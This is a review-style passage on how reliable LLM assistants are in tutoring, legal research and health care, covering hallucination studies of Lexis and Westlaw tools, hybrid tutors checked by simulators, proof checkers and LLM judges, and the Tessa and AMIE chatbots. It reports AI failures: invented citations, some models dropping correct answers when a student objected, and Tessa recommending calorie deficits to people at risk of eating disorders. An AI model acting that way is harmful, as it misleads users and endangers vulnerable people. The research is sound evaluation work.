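Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced some of the students' existing engagement with their courses. Its users were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

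In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education researcher Brendan Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant caused these losses. He notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode switched on, so the trial barely tested tutoring.

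A rough calculation shows why the effects look too large. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and 15% of students in the same-course sections used it, an average loss of 0.37 SD would require a loss of about 2.5 SD per user. That would put an average student below 99% of the comparison group. Participation would need to fall by 6 SD per user, which is not believable.

Access could have affected non-users in other ways. For example, an official assistant might make students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that readers must consider the wider AI environment. Differences between instructors are another possible explanation, because with only 15 in each group, a few who graded strictly or set fewer online quizzes could noticeably shift the averages. Course grades also depend on each instructor's tests and standards, so they are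 weaker evidence than a common unaided test.

Bartanen's objection is convincing on the size of the effect. The trial doesn't show that answers from course materials harm students, but it provides no evidence that adding such an assistant will raise grades. As with Khanmigo, most students had little interest in using the assistant.

### Testing the promise of "hallucination-free" legal research

Retrieval is harder for legal research than for a course syllabus, because a large legal database contains many rules that courts have since overturned or that apply only in some jurisdictions. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant US legal publishers, added LLM assistants to their databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

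In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law that differs by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test so that they couldn't later pick the ones that produced errors.

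An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly cited. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Legal experts marked all the answers by hand, and a second marking of 48 answers agreed with the first in 85% of cases.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
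|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why coverage matters. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall error rate, but Ask Practical Law AI achieves it by leaving most questions without a complete answer. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong almost half the time. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain an error.

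GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so retrieval probably helped. But the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

### Real citations for false claims

The legal tools made every kind of error shown in the syllabus example. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case by someone else. The search had probably matched his name to a plaintiff named William Luther.

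In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force. It cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

Magesh and colleagues compared each faulty answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the errors by Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's documents often seemed relevant, but mistakes in reasoning about them contributed to 61% of its errors, and better search would do little to prevent such mistakes. In one case, a court was describing the defendant's position, and the tool reported it as the court's own.

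Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software blocked citations to overruled cases but left the claims in place. If so, this safeguard made the errors harder to find, because lawyers had no citation to follow to the overruled case.

### How the publishers replied

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then complained to Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it was not meant to do and should have used AI-Assisted Research. It gave the researchers access after the study came out, and they found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

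Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask, as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. But outsiders can't assess the company's figure without seeing its questions and how it marked the answers.

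LexisNexis publicised the study as a win over its rival. When it released a new version of its tool, it said "our promise is not perfection", but that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues object that this defines hallucination too narrowly. If a citation only has to link to a real document, a tool that cited the same famous case in every answer would meet the standard.

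### Newer tests and court cases

These results are out of date, because the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024 and both companies have since released new products. There seems to be no independent public retest of the current Westlaw and Lexis tools. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) was still citing the old figure of about one error in six questions.

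The closest thing to a retest, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covers other products. In July 2025, the testing company put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT, which could search the web, and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

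The specialist tools outperformed ChatGPT mainly on their sources, scoring six points higher on average. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved the law of more than one state or court system.

The error rates of 33% and 20%, reported a year apart, are not directly comparable because the questions and marking were different, and the accuracy scores cover only questions that the products answered. Companies also had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. None of the products tested came from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, although an earlier Vals AI report had covered Thomson Reuters' assistant CoCounsel on other kinds of legal work (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025).

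Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which false citations did not steadily decline. GPT-5.1, since superseded, produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 1,264 from 2026. Greater use of AI and closer checking by courts could explain much of that growth. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes most of the earlier incidents to consumer chatbots rather than legal research products.

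But professional tools appear in court records too. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel (*U.S. v. Farris*, described in beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, 2026). One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle.

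The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Software can look up whether a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case to confirm that it supports the claim and check whether it still applies. This work takes up much of the time that the assistant was supposed to save.

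## Hybrid tutors: a program settles correctness and a language model writes the words

Software can check part of an answer in circuits, programming and formal proof, though it cannot reliably judge whether a case supports a lawyer's claim. Hybrid tutors use such software alongside an LLM. The software can supply the facts before the LLM writes, or it can test a draft afterwards, and the choice affects which errors still reach the student.

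### Taking the facts from a simulator

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CircuTutor*, describe a tutor for problems about batteries, switches and bulbs. It works in five steps:

1. The software converts a picture of a textbook problem into a structured description of the circuit and the answer options. It then checks that the description is complete and that a circuit simulator can solve it.
2. The student experiments with the voltage, the resistances or the switch, then chooses an answer.
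3. The simulator calculates the voltage, current and power for each bulb before and after the switch moves. More power means a brighter bulb.
4. Rules compare these changes with the ones the student's answer implies, and select the first misconception that fits. If none fits, the tutor gives a general explanation of the discrepancy.
5. The tutor sets a follow-up exercise on the same misconception. An LLM can vary the wording, but the software tests the new exercise in the simulator before using it.

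Suppose bulb A is on the main line, bulb B is on a branch, and closing a switch adds bulb C on a parallel branch. The simulator would show A getting brighter, B getting dimmer and C lighting up. A student who predicts that only C will change has probably considered just the part of the circuit near the switch, which is one of the four misconceptions in the rules.

The paper describes the LLM's role in two ways. In one passage, the LLM only varies the follow-up exercises. In another, the LLM, Qwen3.6, writes the diagnosis and the causal explanation from the simulator's results. In the second version, the numbers would still be right, but the LLM could misdescribe them.

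Three experts in physics education rated 24 examples of the tutor's support on a five-point scale. Their ratings for physical correctness, which the simulator can calculate, were 4 or 5 in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for the accuracy of the diagnosis, 53% for the completeness of the causal explanation and 43% for the relevance of the follow-up exercise.

*Software Engineering Educational Experience in Building an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2023) describes a programming tutor that divides the work in a similar way. A repair engine finds a correction to the student's program and marks the location of the error. An LLM then uses the correction to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The LLM doesn't have to find the bug, but it can still explain it badly.

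Program-first designs only cover problems that the program can handle. A program can also take its hints from earlier students' solutions, which saves writing rules. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method could supply a correct next step in logic proofs more than 80% of the time. Its coverage is much lower in programming, where even a simple exercise has so many solutions that a student's half-finished program may match none of the earlier students' work.

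### Testing a hint on a simulated student

*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks feedback after an LLM writes it. The system gives a student one sentence about a bug in a Python program only if a longer explanation of the same bug helps a weaker LLM fix it.

The system first runs the student's program on a set of tests and records one that fails. GPT-4 then writes ten corrected versions, and the system keeps the one closest to the student's program among those that pass every test. The system puts the failed test and the corrected program in a prompt, and GPT-4 writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint.

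GPT-3.5 simulates the student. It tries to fix the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it, and the tests determine which attempts succeed. The system releases the hint if the explanation adds at least three successes, or if at least five attempts succeed with it and no fewer than without it. Otherwise, the system starts again, and after three failed rounds it gives no hint.

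In one case, a student's program reported that every word was a palindrome because it reversed the original word and then compared the result with itself. GPT-3.5 fixed the program twice without GPT-4's explanation of the bug and six times with it, so the system released the hint. In another case, GPT-4 wrote three explanations that misidentified the bug. When the system tested each one, GPT-3.5 fixed the program eight, six and five times without the explanation but never with it, so the system rejected all three.

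Two experienced tutors judged the hints for 79 faulty programs from real students. A good hint had to be correct, useful and easy to understand, and leave the student some work to do. The table combines the three sets of programs in the study.

| Source of the hint | Coverage | Good hints among those released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the problem and the student's program | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-4 with a failed test and a corrected program too | 100% | 89% |
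| The same, checked by GPT-3.5, one attempt | 56% | 94% |
| The same, checked by GPT-3.5, up to three attempts | 78% | 96% |
| The same, checked by GPT-4, up to three attempts | 95% | 91% |
| Human tutors | 100% | 92% |

Running the program and supplying a tested correction removed about half of the bad hints without reducing coverage. Adding the simulated student removed more, but left about a fifth of the programs without a hint.

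GPT-4 was a worse checker of explanations than GPT-3.5. It could often fix the program even when the explanation was wrong, so a successful fix was weak evidence that the explanation was right. A stronger model is a better checker only if its success on the test depends on the correctness of what it is checking.

### What a checker does to the error rate

In a hypothetical example, an LLM writes 1,000 draft messages, and 10% of them are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong drafts but also blocks 5% of the good ones.

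| | Drafts | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

Of every 1,000 drafts, the checker releases 865, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are wrong. It reduces the error rate by a factor of almost nine, but a third of the drafts it blocks are good.

In general, let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share released is

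ea + (1 − e)(1 − r),

and the error rate among released messages is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

If errors are independent, a ten-message dialogue has about an 11% chance of containing at least one error with this checker, compared with 65% without it. A tutor that holds many long conversations would still mislead some students.

The tutor can recover most of the lost coverage by writing a new draft after each rejection. With up to three attempts and the same rates each time, it would answer 99.8% of requests, and the error rate among released messages would stay at 1.2%. In practice, a problem that produces one bad draft is likely to produce another, so later attempts would work less well.

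Phung and colleagues' simulated student was a much less accurate checker than this one. If the system's first drafts were as good as the unchecked hints, the simulated student let through about 29% of the bad hints and blocked about 41% of the good ones in a single attempt. These estimates are rough because there were only eight or nine bad hints to catch, but they show that the system's high precision came partly from blocking many good hints, which is why it needed three attempts.

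### When the checker makes the same mistake

The 1.2% figure is based on the assumption that the checker is equally likely to catch any wrong draft. If half of the 100 wrong drafts instead come from an error that the checker also makes, it accepts all 50 of those, plus 5 of the other 50. The tutor then releases 910 messages, 55 of them wrong, for an error rate of 6%.

If the checker shared every mistake, it would accept all 100 wrong drafts and still block 45 good ones. The error rate among released messages would be 100/955, or 10.5%, slightly higher than the 10% without a checker.

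Repeating the check doesn't solve this. When half the mistakes are shared, a second pass by the same checker still accepts those 50 wrong drafts, and the error rate only falls from 6.0% to 5.9%. If the second pass erred independently, it would also block another 43 good drafts. A different kind of check, such as running the code, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

But an LLM that checks its own work does not necessarily repeat its mistakes. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote mathematics hints and then rejected 14% of them as inaccurate or unsuitable for the students' grade. A human review found no further errors. A model may be better at checking a finished mathematics explanation than at writing one.

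### Translating a student's proof

Proof checkers offer a much stronger test than a simulated student. Lean is a programming language that reports an error unless every step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results. Students find its notation hard to learn, so Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, try to hide it by having an LLM translate between Lean and ordinary language.

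LeanTutor has three parts. The first translates the student's proof one step at a time, with a teacher's solution in the prompt, and runs each step through Lean. If Lean reports only that the proof is unfinished, the tutor accepts the step. Any other message counts as a student error, and the translation stops.

The second part looks for a way to finish the proof. An LLM suggests 12 possible next steps, Lean discards those that do not work, and the program continues from the remaining ones until it finds a complete proof or reaches a limit of eight steps. In the third part, an LLM writes a description of the error, a hint and an explicit next step.

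For example, a student might try to prove that a + b = b + a by induction on b, which means proving it for b = 0 and then showing that if it holds for some number d, it also holds for d + 1. The student reaches (a + d) + 1 = (d + a) + 1 and says the two sides are equal. That step relies on the assumption that a + d = d + a, which the student has not mentioned. Lean would reject the step, and LeanTutor could ask what the student has assumed about d.

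This depends on the translation being faithful, and translation was the weakest part of the system. Patel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on proofs about the natural numbers that they had written themselves.

| Translated faithfully | Without the teacher's solution | With the teacher's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 33% | 57% |
| Complete correct proofs | 7% | 18% |
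| Incorrect proofs, up to the first error | 14% | 30% |

Larger models would almost certainly do better, but an unfaithful translation can cause two kinds of mistake. Lean may report an error the student didn't make if the LLM mistranslates a valid step, and it will accept a proof the student didn't write if the LLM adds an assumption the student left out. The second mistake is a realistic danger because the LLM can copy from the teacher's solution. In about half of its mistranslations, it replaced the student's step with one from that solution.

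The table does not give the false acceptance or false rejection rate, because Lean can still reach the right verdict from an unfaithful translation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the tutor can't distinguish a student's error from a translation error, though they say spot checks suggested this was not a big issue.

Two graduate students also rated the feedback on 21 faulty proofs. LeanTutor's hints scored 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.1 for the same LLM without Lean, and its suggested next steps scored 3.7 compared with 2.8. Both versions scored 3.4 for identifying the error. The 21 proofs all came from the 30% of incorrect proofs that LeanTutor had translated successfully, so the scores describe its best cases and cannot show how accurate its feedback would be for a class.

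### Feedback on proofs without a proof checker

Gohr, Lawn and colleagues chose not to use a proof checker in their system at Imperial College London (*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, 2026). The system uses LLMs throughout, so it is a useful comparison with LeanTutor. In its most successful version, one LLM call writes a mark scheme for the question, and another uses the scheme to write feedback on the student's answer.

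They argue that formal proof checking misses much of what students need. A proof can be valid but needlessly complicated, and an incomplete proof may contain a good idea that deserves credit. In some geometry questions, most of the difficulty is in turning a description into a mathematical problem, which has to happen before a proof checker can be used.

To measure the feedback, Gohr and colleagues had a second LLM infer a mark from 0 to 5 using only the question and the feedback. They compared the inferred marks with human marks for 65 solutions written by three students on the team. For the best version, which used GPT-4.1, the inferred marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on which of five LLMs inferred them. The marks of two human markers correlated at 0.49 and were identical for only 32% of the solutions.

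This doesn't show that the system is better than a human marker. With 65 solutions, the true human correlation could plausibly be from 0.28 to 0.66. The researchers also compared the system with marks they had reconciled after reviewing every disagreement. Those marks should be more reliable than one marker's judgement, and therefore easier to correlate with.

The method also detects false statements poorly. Feedback can misstate a theorem and still give the right impression of a solution's quality, so the inferred mark would barely change. The results also depend on which LLM reads the feedback. For one version that used GPT-5, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.55.

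For students at Imperial, the developers limited the system to assigned homework questions and had another LLM, o1-mini, write model answers in advance. This improved the feedback, but nobody edited the answers, so an error in one could affect the feedback to every student who attempted that question.

### What students learned

There is little evidence on whether hybrid tutors help students learn. The studies of LeanTutor and the simulated student measured only the quality of the feedback. In a small trial of CircuTutor, 30 students spent 20 minutes on four circuit problems. Half used the tutor, and the others had a handout, written explanations and an ordinary simulator.

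| Average score | CircuTutor | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 62% | 73% |
| After | 74% | 59% |
| New types of circuit | 72% | 75% |

After adjustment for first-test scores, the CircuTutor group did significantly better on the second test. But much of the difference comes from the comparison group's 14-point fall, which is hard to attribute to a handout and may reflect a harder test or chance. The groups did not differ significantly on new types of circuit, although the paper concludes that CircuTutor improved performance there too.

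The strongest trial, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested an algorithm that chooses the next practice problem rather than one that settles correctness. The researchers ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed results for 770 students. All of them had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while the algorithm chose the difficulty for the rest.

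Corbett and Anderson's knowledge tracing records each attempt as right or wrong, which suits short algebra steps. It works badly for writing programs, because students rarely get a program right on the first attempt and many failures are only typing errors. Chung and colleagues instead estimate each student's starting level, highest reachable level and speed of learning in each module. An LLM helps by estimating how many of the student's attempts were serious and how useful the conversation was.

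The algorithm keeps a range of possible values for the three numbers. After each problem, it updates the probabilities of those values, simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, and gives the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result.

In a written exam without AI, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher. The effect is modest, but the comparison is demanding because both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. According to The Hechinger Report, the personalised group practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. The extra practice may explain much of the gain, which is consistent with the researchers' analysis. Students who were new to Python gained most. All participants had volunteered for the course.

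The trial shows that choosing suitable problems can help. It did not compare the algorithm with ordinary knowledge tracing, so it leaves open whether the LLM's judgements of students' attempts and conversations added much, and they may have added little. The trial also can't show what the chatbot contributed, because every student had it.

### Controlling how much the tutor reveals

A program can also limit the help that an LLM gives. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete solution. Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest permitted level based on the student's record. The student's messages are not an input to this code, so students can't raise the limit by arguing for more help. Another program removes solution code from the reply, and an LLM judge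 reviews risky replies without seeing the student's message.

In the first test with scripted students, the judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests for help. Some limits were too low for a confident student with a bug to get any useful advice. But other rejections were correct: the tutor had instructions to support its statements with course material, and when its search found nothing relevant, the LLM invented a citation.

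After several rounds of changes, the judge sent back none of these replies, and every reply in the test stayed within its limit. But each round had only about two dozen messages, and Pisan used the same scripts to find the faults and to confirm the fixes. Even if all 24 messages had been honest requests, a result of zero would fit a true rate of up to about 12%.

*An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (Riazi and Rooshenas, 2027) describes a tutor that reverses the usual division of work. An LLM diagnoses errors in a student's database diagram, but the tutor hides the diagnosis at first. The student answers questions that teachers wrote in advance, and the LLM only selects which ones to ask. If the student wants more help, the tutor asks a prepared question with details about the diagram filled in, then gives a general hint, and finally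 discusses the specific correction.

This order gives students a chance to correct the diagram before they see the LLM's opinion, and it sometimes kept inaccurate details from them. It does not help when the LLM misses an error, because the tutor then skips the questions and tells the student the work looks right. In a course where 48 students used the editor, the tutor identified errors on 250 occasions. Students then changed the relevant part of the diagram 128 times, and 71% of those changes at least partly followed the hidden diagnosis. The study did not measure how often the diagnosis was correct.

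### Three views on dividing the work

Mishra (2026), in *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, proposes dividing the work by type of learning. Intelligent tutoring systems would teach well-defined material, where precision matters, and LLMs would help students explore ideas and connect subjects. He considers an LLM's variability an advantage in the second role.

This works well for brainstorming, where a strange suggestion does little harm. But a student exploring the causes of a war or the uses of calculus still needs accurate facts, and the part of the system that could check them is no longer involved. Students also switch between the two kinds of learning within a conversation, for example when someone solving an equation asks why subtraction undoes addition.

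Vanacore and colleagues propose keeping knowledge tracing, maps of which topics depend on others, and programs that detect frustration or guessing. In each exchange, an LLM would use the results from these tools to conduct the dialogue. After a wrong answer, for example, knowledge tracing would estimate whether the student had slipped or didn't know the rule.

The formula for an incorrect step gives this estimate. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, a wrong step by a student with a 95% chance of knowing the rule has about a 70% chance of being a slip. The LLM might then just encourage the student to check the line again. If the student has only a 40% chance of knowing the rule, the chance of a slip is about 8%, and the LLM should ask how the student got the answer or work through an example.

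This proposal uses each part for what it does well, and it addresses the evidence that LLMs estimate students' knowledge poorly. It doesn't, by itself, ensure that the LLM's explanations are true. Vanacore and colleagues also say such combinations are at an early stage and need further validation.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) offers a more detailed vocabulary, with thirteen ways to connect LLMs and rules. The patterns come mainly from software that applies explicit rules to documents and conversations, but several closely match the tutors above.

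| Pattern | How it divides the work | Similar tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | The LLM turns text into proposed facts, and rules accept or reject them | LeanTutor's translation |
| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | The LLM suggests an answer, and rules admit or refuse it | Phung and colleagues' hints |
| Critique and Repair | The LLM tries again after a rejection, up to a limit | The three attempts at each hint |
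| Rules Steer the Model | Rules decide what the LLM has to do next | Pisan's levels of help |
| Model Selects, Rules Write | The LLM chooses among approved passages, and rules display them unchanged | Riazi and Rooshenas's first questions |

Handschuh and colleagues also set out five principles for all the patterns. One is that rules should accept a statement based on evidence they can check, not on the LLM's stated confidence. Another is that different kinds of failure should be kept separate, so that a badly formatted reply never counts as a negative answer. LeanTutor breaks this principle when it treats a translation error as a student error. A safer version would tell the student that it could not read the step, though it would then assess fewer steps.

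They do not assume that a hybrid is always worthwhile. In some of their own measurements, an LLM alone did as well as the hybrid or better.

### Checked answers and unchecked explanations

The main objection to hybrid tutors is that the program checks the student's work but not the language model's explanation. Suppose the program correctly determines that 3x = 25 does not follow from 3x + 5 = 20, but the language model tells the student that the line is wrong because you must always divide before you subtract. That reason is false, and a student who believes it may do worse on the next problem than one who was told only that the line was wrong.

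Two results support this objection. Experts rated CircuTutor's explanations much lower than its physics. In the earlier experiment with logic proofs, the LLM's hints were much better at stating a valid step than at explaining why that step was a good idea.

One response is to limit the LLM to choosing among questions or explanations that teachers have approved. It can then choose badly but can't invent a false rule. However, the tutor loses much of the flexibility that made an LLM attractive, and teachers have to write the material. Developers of older tutors check explanations by reading them in advance, not with rules. This also works for generated text that the tutor can reuse.

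Another way to check an explanation is to test whether it leads the simulated student to the right correction. This test caught explanations that pointed to the wrong bug. But an explanation can lead to the right correction for a false reason, and GPT-4's success with wrong explanations shows how easily such a test can fail.

Programs can also check some of the claims in an explanation. CircuTutor builds its causal explanation from a template, and a simulator determines whether each current or voltage rises or falls. An algebra tutor could similarly test every equation in a reply. General statements about when to divide or subtract are harder to test. Handschuh and colleagues describe a simple check that a reply contains the word for the rules' decision, but if that word is "correct", a reply that says a line is "not correct" would also pass.

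The most persuasive reply is that the verdict on correctness is worth protecting even if the explanation remains uncertain. On the truss problems, some recent models abandoned correct work when a student objected. A solver's result does not change when a student objects, so a tutor that enforces it would prevent that error.

Enforcing the program's verdict can also cause errors when the program answers a different question from the one under discussion. In the fencing experiment, enforcing it would have meant rejecting a participant's correct reply about a yard without a gate.

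## Assistants in health care and company policy: scripts, clinician approval and logic checks

A circuit tutor can rely on a simulator because physics determines which bulb gets brighter. No program can compute the right reply to someone who hates their body, and a diagnosis is usually a judgement based on incomplete evidence. Deciding whether an employee qualifies for parental leave is more like solving an algebra problem, provided the company's policy is clear.

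Developers have limited assistants for health care and company policy in different ways. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally used only prewritten messages. One version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviews patients but leaves all advice to a physician. Amazon sells a checker that translates a company's policy and a chatbot's answer into logic, then tests whether the answer follows from the policy.

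### Tessa's script

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a programme for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of developing an eating disorder. The programme had an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as media images, exercise and critical comments. Psychologists adapted it from an online course that had worked better with human moderators, but moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) list control over the replies as one advantage of a script.

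Tessa's algorithm still classified a user's message as positive, negative or unsure and picked a matching reply, and certain keywords triggered other modules, including one for crises. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues for this reason that Tessa was never truly rule-based. A person had written every reply in advance, so the algorithm could not write a new one, but it could pick one that didn't suit the conversation.

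The team reviewed messages from 2,409 users and found that Tessa's main problem was handling unexpected replies. When it asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back. Another user wrote that conversations about body image were "only hurting myself". The phrase set off the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then got stuck in a loop. The user gave up and did not return.

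Tessa also couldn't answer most questions. When a user asked how to follow its advice, it replied that it didn't know yet and repeated the same prompt.

The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. A user who planned not to eat would now get thanks for thinking about the question. This reply no longer rewards the plan, but it still doesn't address it. After many such changes, the reviewers read another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. However, they spent less than two seconds on each line and had no fixed criteria for what counted as a problem.

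*Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the scripted programme reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women in a randomised trial, and that it may reduce the number who develop an eating disorder. The programme was for prevention, so the researchers excluded women who already screened positive for an eating disorder. They gave those women details of treatment providers and of a helpline run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded Tessa's development.

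### Generated replies and the withdrawal

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. The feature let Tessa answer questions the script didn't cover, but it removed the script's main guarantee, that every reply had been written in advance. The trial had not tested this feature.

In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and move towards automated help, including the chatbot Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa that May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended losing one to two pounds a week, with a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after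 Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

The advice would look ordinary on a dieting website, so a check for factual errors would probably have passed it. It was dangerous because of who was likely to read it. The assistant's specification therefore had to cover its likely readers as well as factual accuracy.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says it was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would have refused it. Either way, the psychologists who wrote the script did not control the software that ran it.

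Generated text may not explain every complaint. In October 2022 the director of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws says this advice was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that her team wrote it. If both are right, someone else wrote the advice, and it reached users without the review that the original script had received.

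### AMIE: a medical interview without advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's LLM system for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that may not give patients individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to them. It works in four steps:

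1. An LLM asks about symptoms, medicines and medical history. It builds a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions that help to distinguish between them.
2. Before the patient sees a message, a separate LLM prompt checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.
3. After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
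4. A physician reads the note and the transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Teachers supervising LearnLM approved every message before a student saw it. AMIE's physician can review the interview at any time after it ends, so only an LLM checks the messages during the interview.

No program can settle whether a message contains individual advice. The researchers defined "individual advice" and gave the checking LLM many examples, but people still disagree about what counts. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, their agreement was 80%.

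### Sixty simulated patients

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
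|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE therefore appeared to break its rule in six of the 60 interviews, though the evaluator considered none of these a definite violation. In one borderline case, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. But only one evaluator judged each interview, which is a weak test of such an ambiguous rule.

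The comparison with clinicians is less informative than it looks because they had no training in interviewing patients by text while withholding their opinions, which is unusual for physicians. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also used an LLM to grade the diagnoses against the scenarios' answers.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the review did little to improve the diagnosis, as the physicians' edits made it better in four scenarios and worse in 13. Evaluators judged that 43% of the messages to patients had not received the right edits.

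This casts doubt on the idea that a clinician's approval makes generated advice safe. The physicians did correct details that AMIE had invented, and their approval gives the patient someone to hold accountable. Catching a single dangerous error could also justify many useless edits, but 60 scenarios are too few to show how often physicians would catch one.

### AMIE with real patients

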